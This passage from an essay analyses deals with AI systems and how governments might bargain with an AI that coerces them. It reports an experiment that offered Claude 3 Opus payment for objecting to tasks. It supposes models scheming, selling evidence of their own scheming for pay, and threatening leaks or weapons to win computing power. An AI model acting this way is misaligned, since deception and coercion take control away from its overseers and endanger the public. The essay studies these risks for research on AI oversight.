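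These proposals differ from paying a coercer because the offer comes before any threat and so does not reward one. A developer can also ask for something it can check, such as whether a model revealed altered code in a safety test. It cannot confirm that a model will never harm anyone.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic have tried making a deal with an AI model. To see whether it would stop Claude 3 Opus from deceiving them, they gave the model a way to object to tasks it did not want to do, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted the deal over 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the money. But the donation changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objection directly to Fish. The test therefore provides little evidence that payment could buy restraint, and the model had no weapon to give up.

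A developer might also struggle to know who had accepted its offer, and an agreement with one copy of a model might not bind the others. The model might suspect a trick, since researchers often place models in invented situations without telling them. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research expects AI systems to be wary because developers have a strong incentive to trick them into revealing misconduct. Salib adds that a system that confessed might end up worse off, because its developer could then retrain it or keep it out of use.

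Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton propose that developers mark genuine offers with an "honest" tag and compensate models that they deceive in safety tests. The tag would make offers more believable only if developers never misused it. Pan recommends that developers avoid training models to refuse all deals from trusted people, since that could rule out bargaining later.

Payments could encourage the wrong behaviour, as ransoms do. If a developer paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might scheme in order to sell the evidence. Deals might also attract only the least dangerous systems. Sandler and Arce describe this problem in human groups, where a modest offer satisfies the moderates and leaves the government facing hardliners who prefer violence. An offer of computing power could likewise win over systems with small ambitions and leave those with far larger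 ones. The offer could still help if the systems that accepted it also reported the others.

A government that refused every deal with a machine would rule out both blackmail payments and offers that might have prevented a threat. It could instead refuse demands backed by threats but allow offers made before any threat. This distinction would be harder to maintain if a system announced that it had found a dangerous weapon design and politely asked what the information was worth.

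### Leaders who see nothing to bargain with

A government might also fail to negotiate because its leaders never realise that negotiation is possible. Goldstein expects some officials to see AI systems only as obedient servants. These officials would in effect put their own chance of victory at 1, and the bargaining model is of little use to people who think this way.

If fighting would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are dividing, humans who were certain of winning would accept no less than 0.8 of it. An AI system that thought the odds were even would want at least 0.4, so no division could satisfy both.

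Leaders who refuse to negotiate because they doubt an AI system can carry out its threat differ from those who refuse on principle. A larger threat would put pressure on a government that believed it but wanted to preserve its reputation. It would have little effect on the doubters, at least until a demonstration or an attack changed their minds.

### When refusal would give way

Refusal is most likely to hold against small threats. In the human case, yielding reduces the target's expected loss by a quarter of L, so if S is 50, the target refuses every demand when L is 200 or less. If hostility to machines raised S to 200, the target would refuse every demand when L was 800 or less. An AI system that threatened to leak documents or damage a few computers might therefore do worse than a human making the same threat.

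People who refused to negotiate only out of hostility would probably give in as the threatened loss grew, because they would have to risk a greater loss to keep refusing. A policy of refusal could last longer if leaders expected a concession to bring further threats on the same scale. It would be weakest if the threat were believable, the promise of restraint were fairly convincing, and nobody expected another AI system to be able to repeat the threat.

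Leaders can also lower S by hiding a concession or letting someone else make it. In 1985, hijackers of an American airliner demanded that Israel release more than 700 prisoners. Israel freed some during the crisis, saying the release was unrelated, and freed 700 more after the hijackers released the last hostages. The United States kept its policy against concessions intact. A government facing an AI coercer might let a company supply the computing power the AI demands and call it an ordinary sale.

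Keeping a deal secret limits the political damage to the government and prevents other AI systems from learning that threats work. But the coercer would still know that its threat had worked, and it could publish the agreement if a reputation for success became more useful to it than the government's cooperation. While the Reagan administration's arms sales to Iran were still secret, kidnappers in Lebanon continued to seize hostages, which gave them more people to trade. The sales became public in late 1986.
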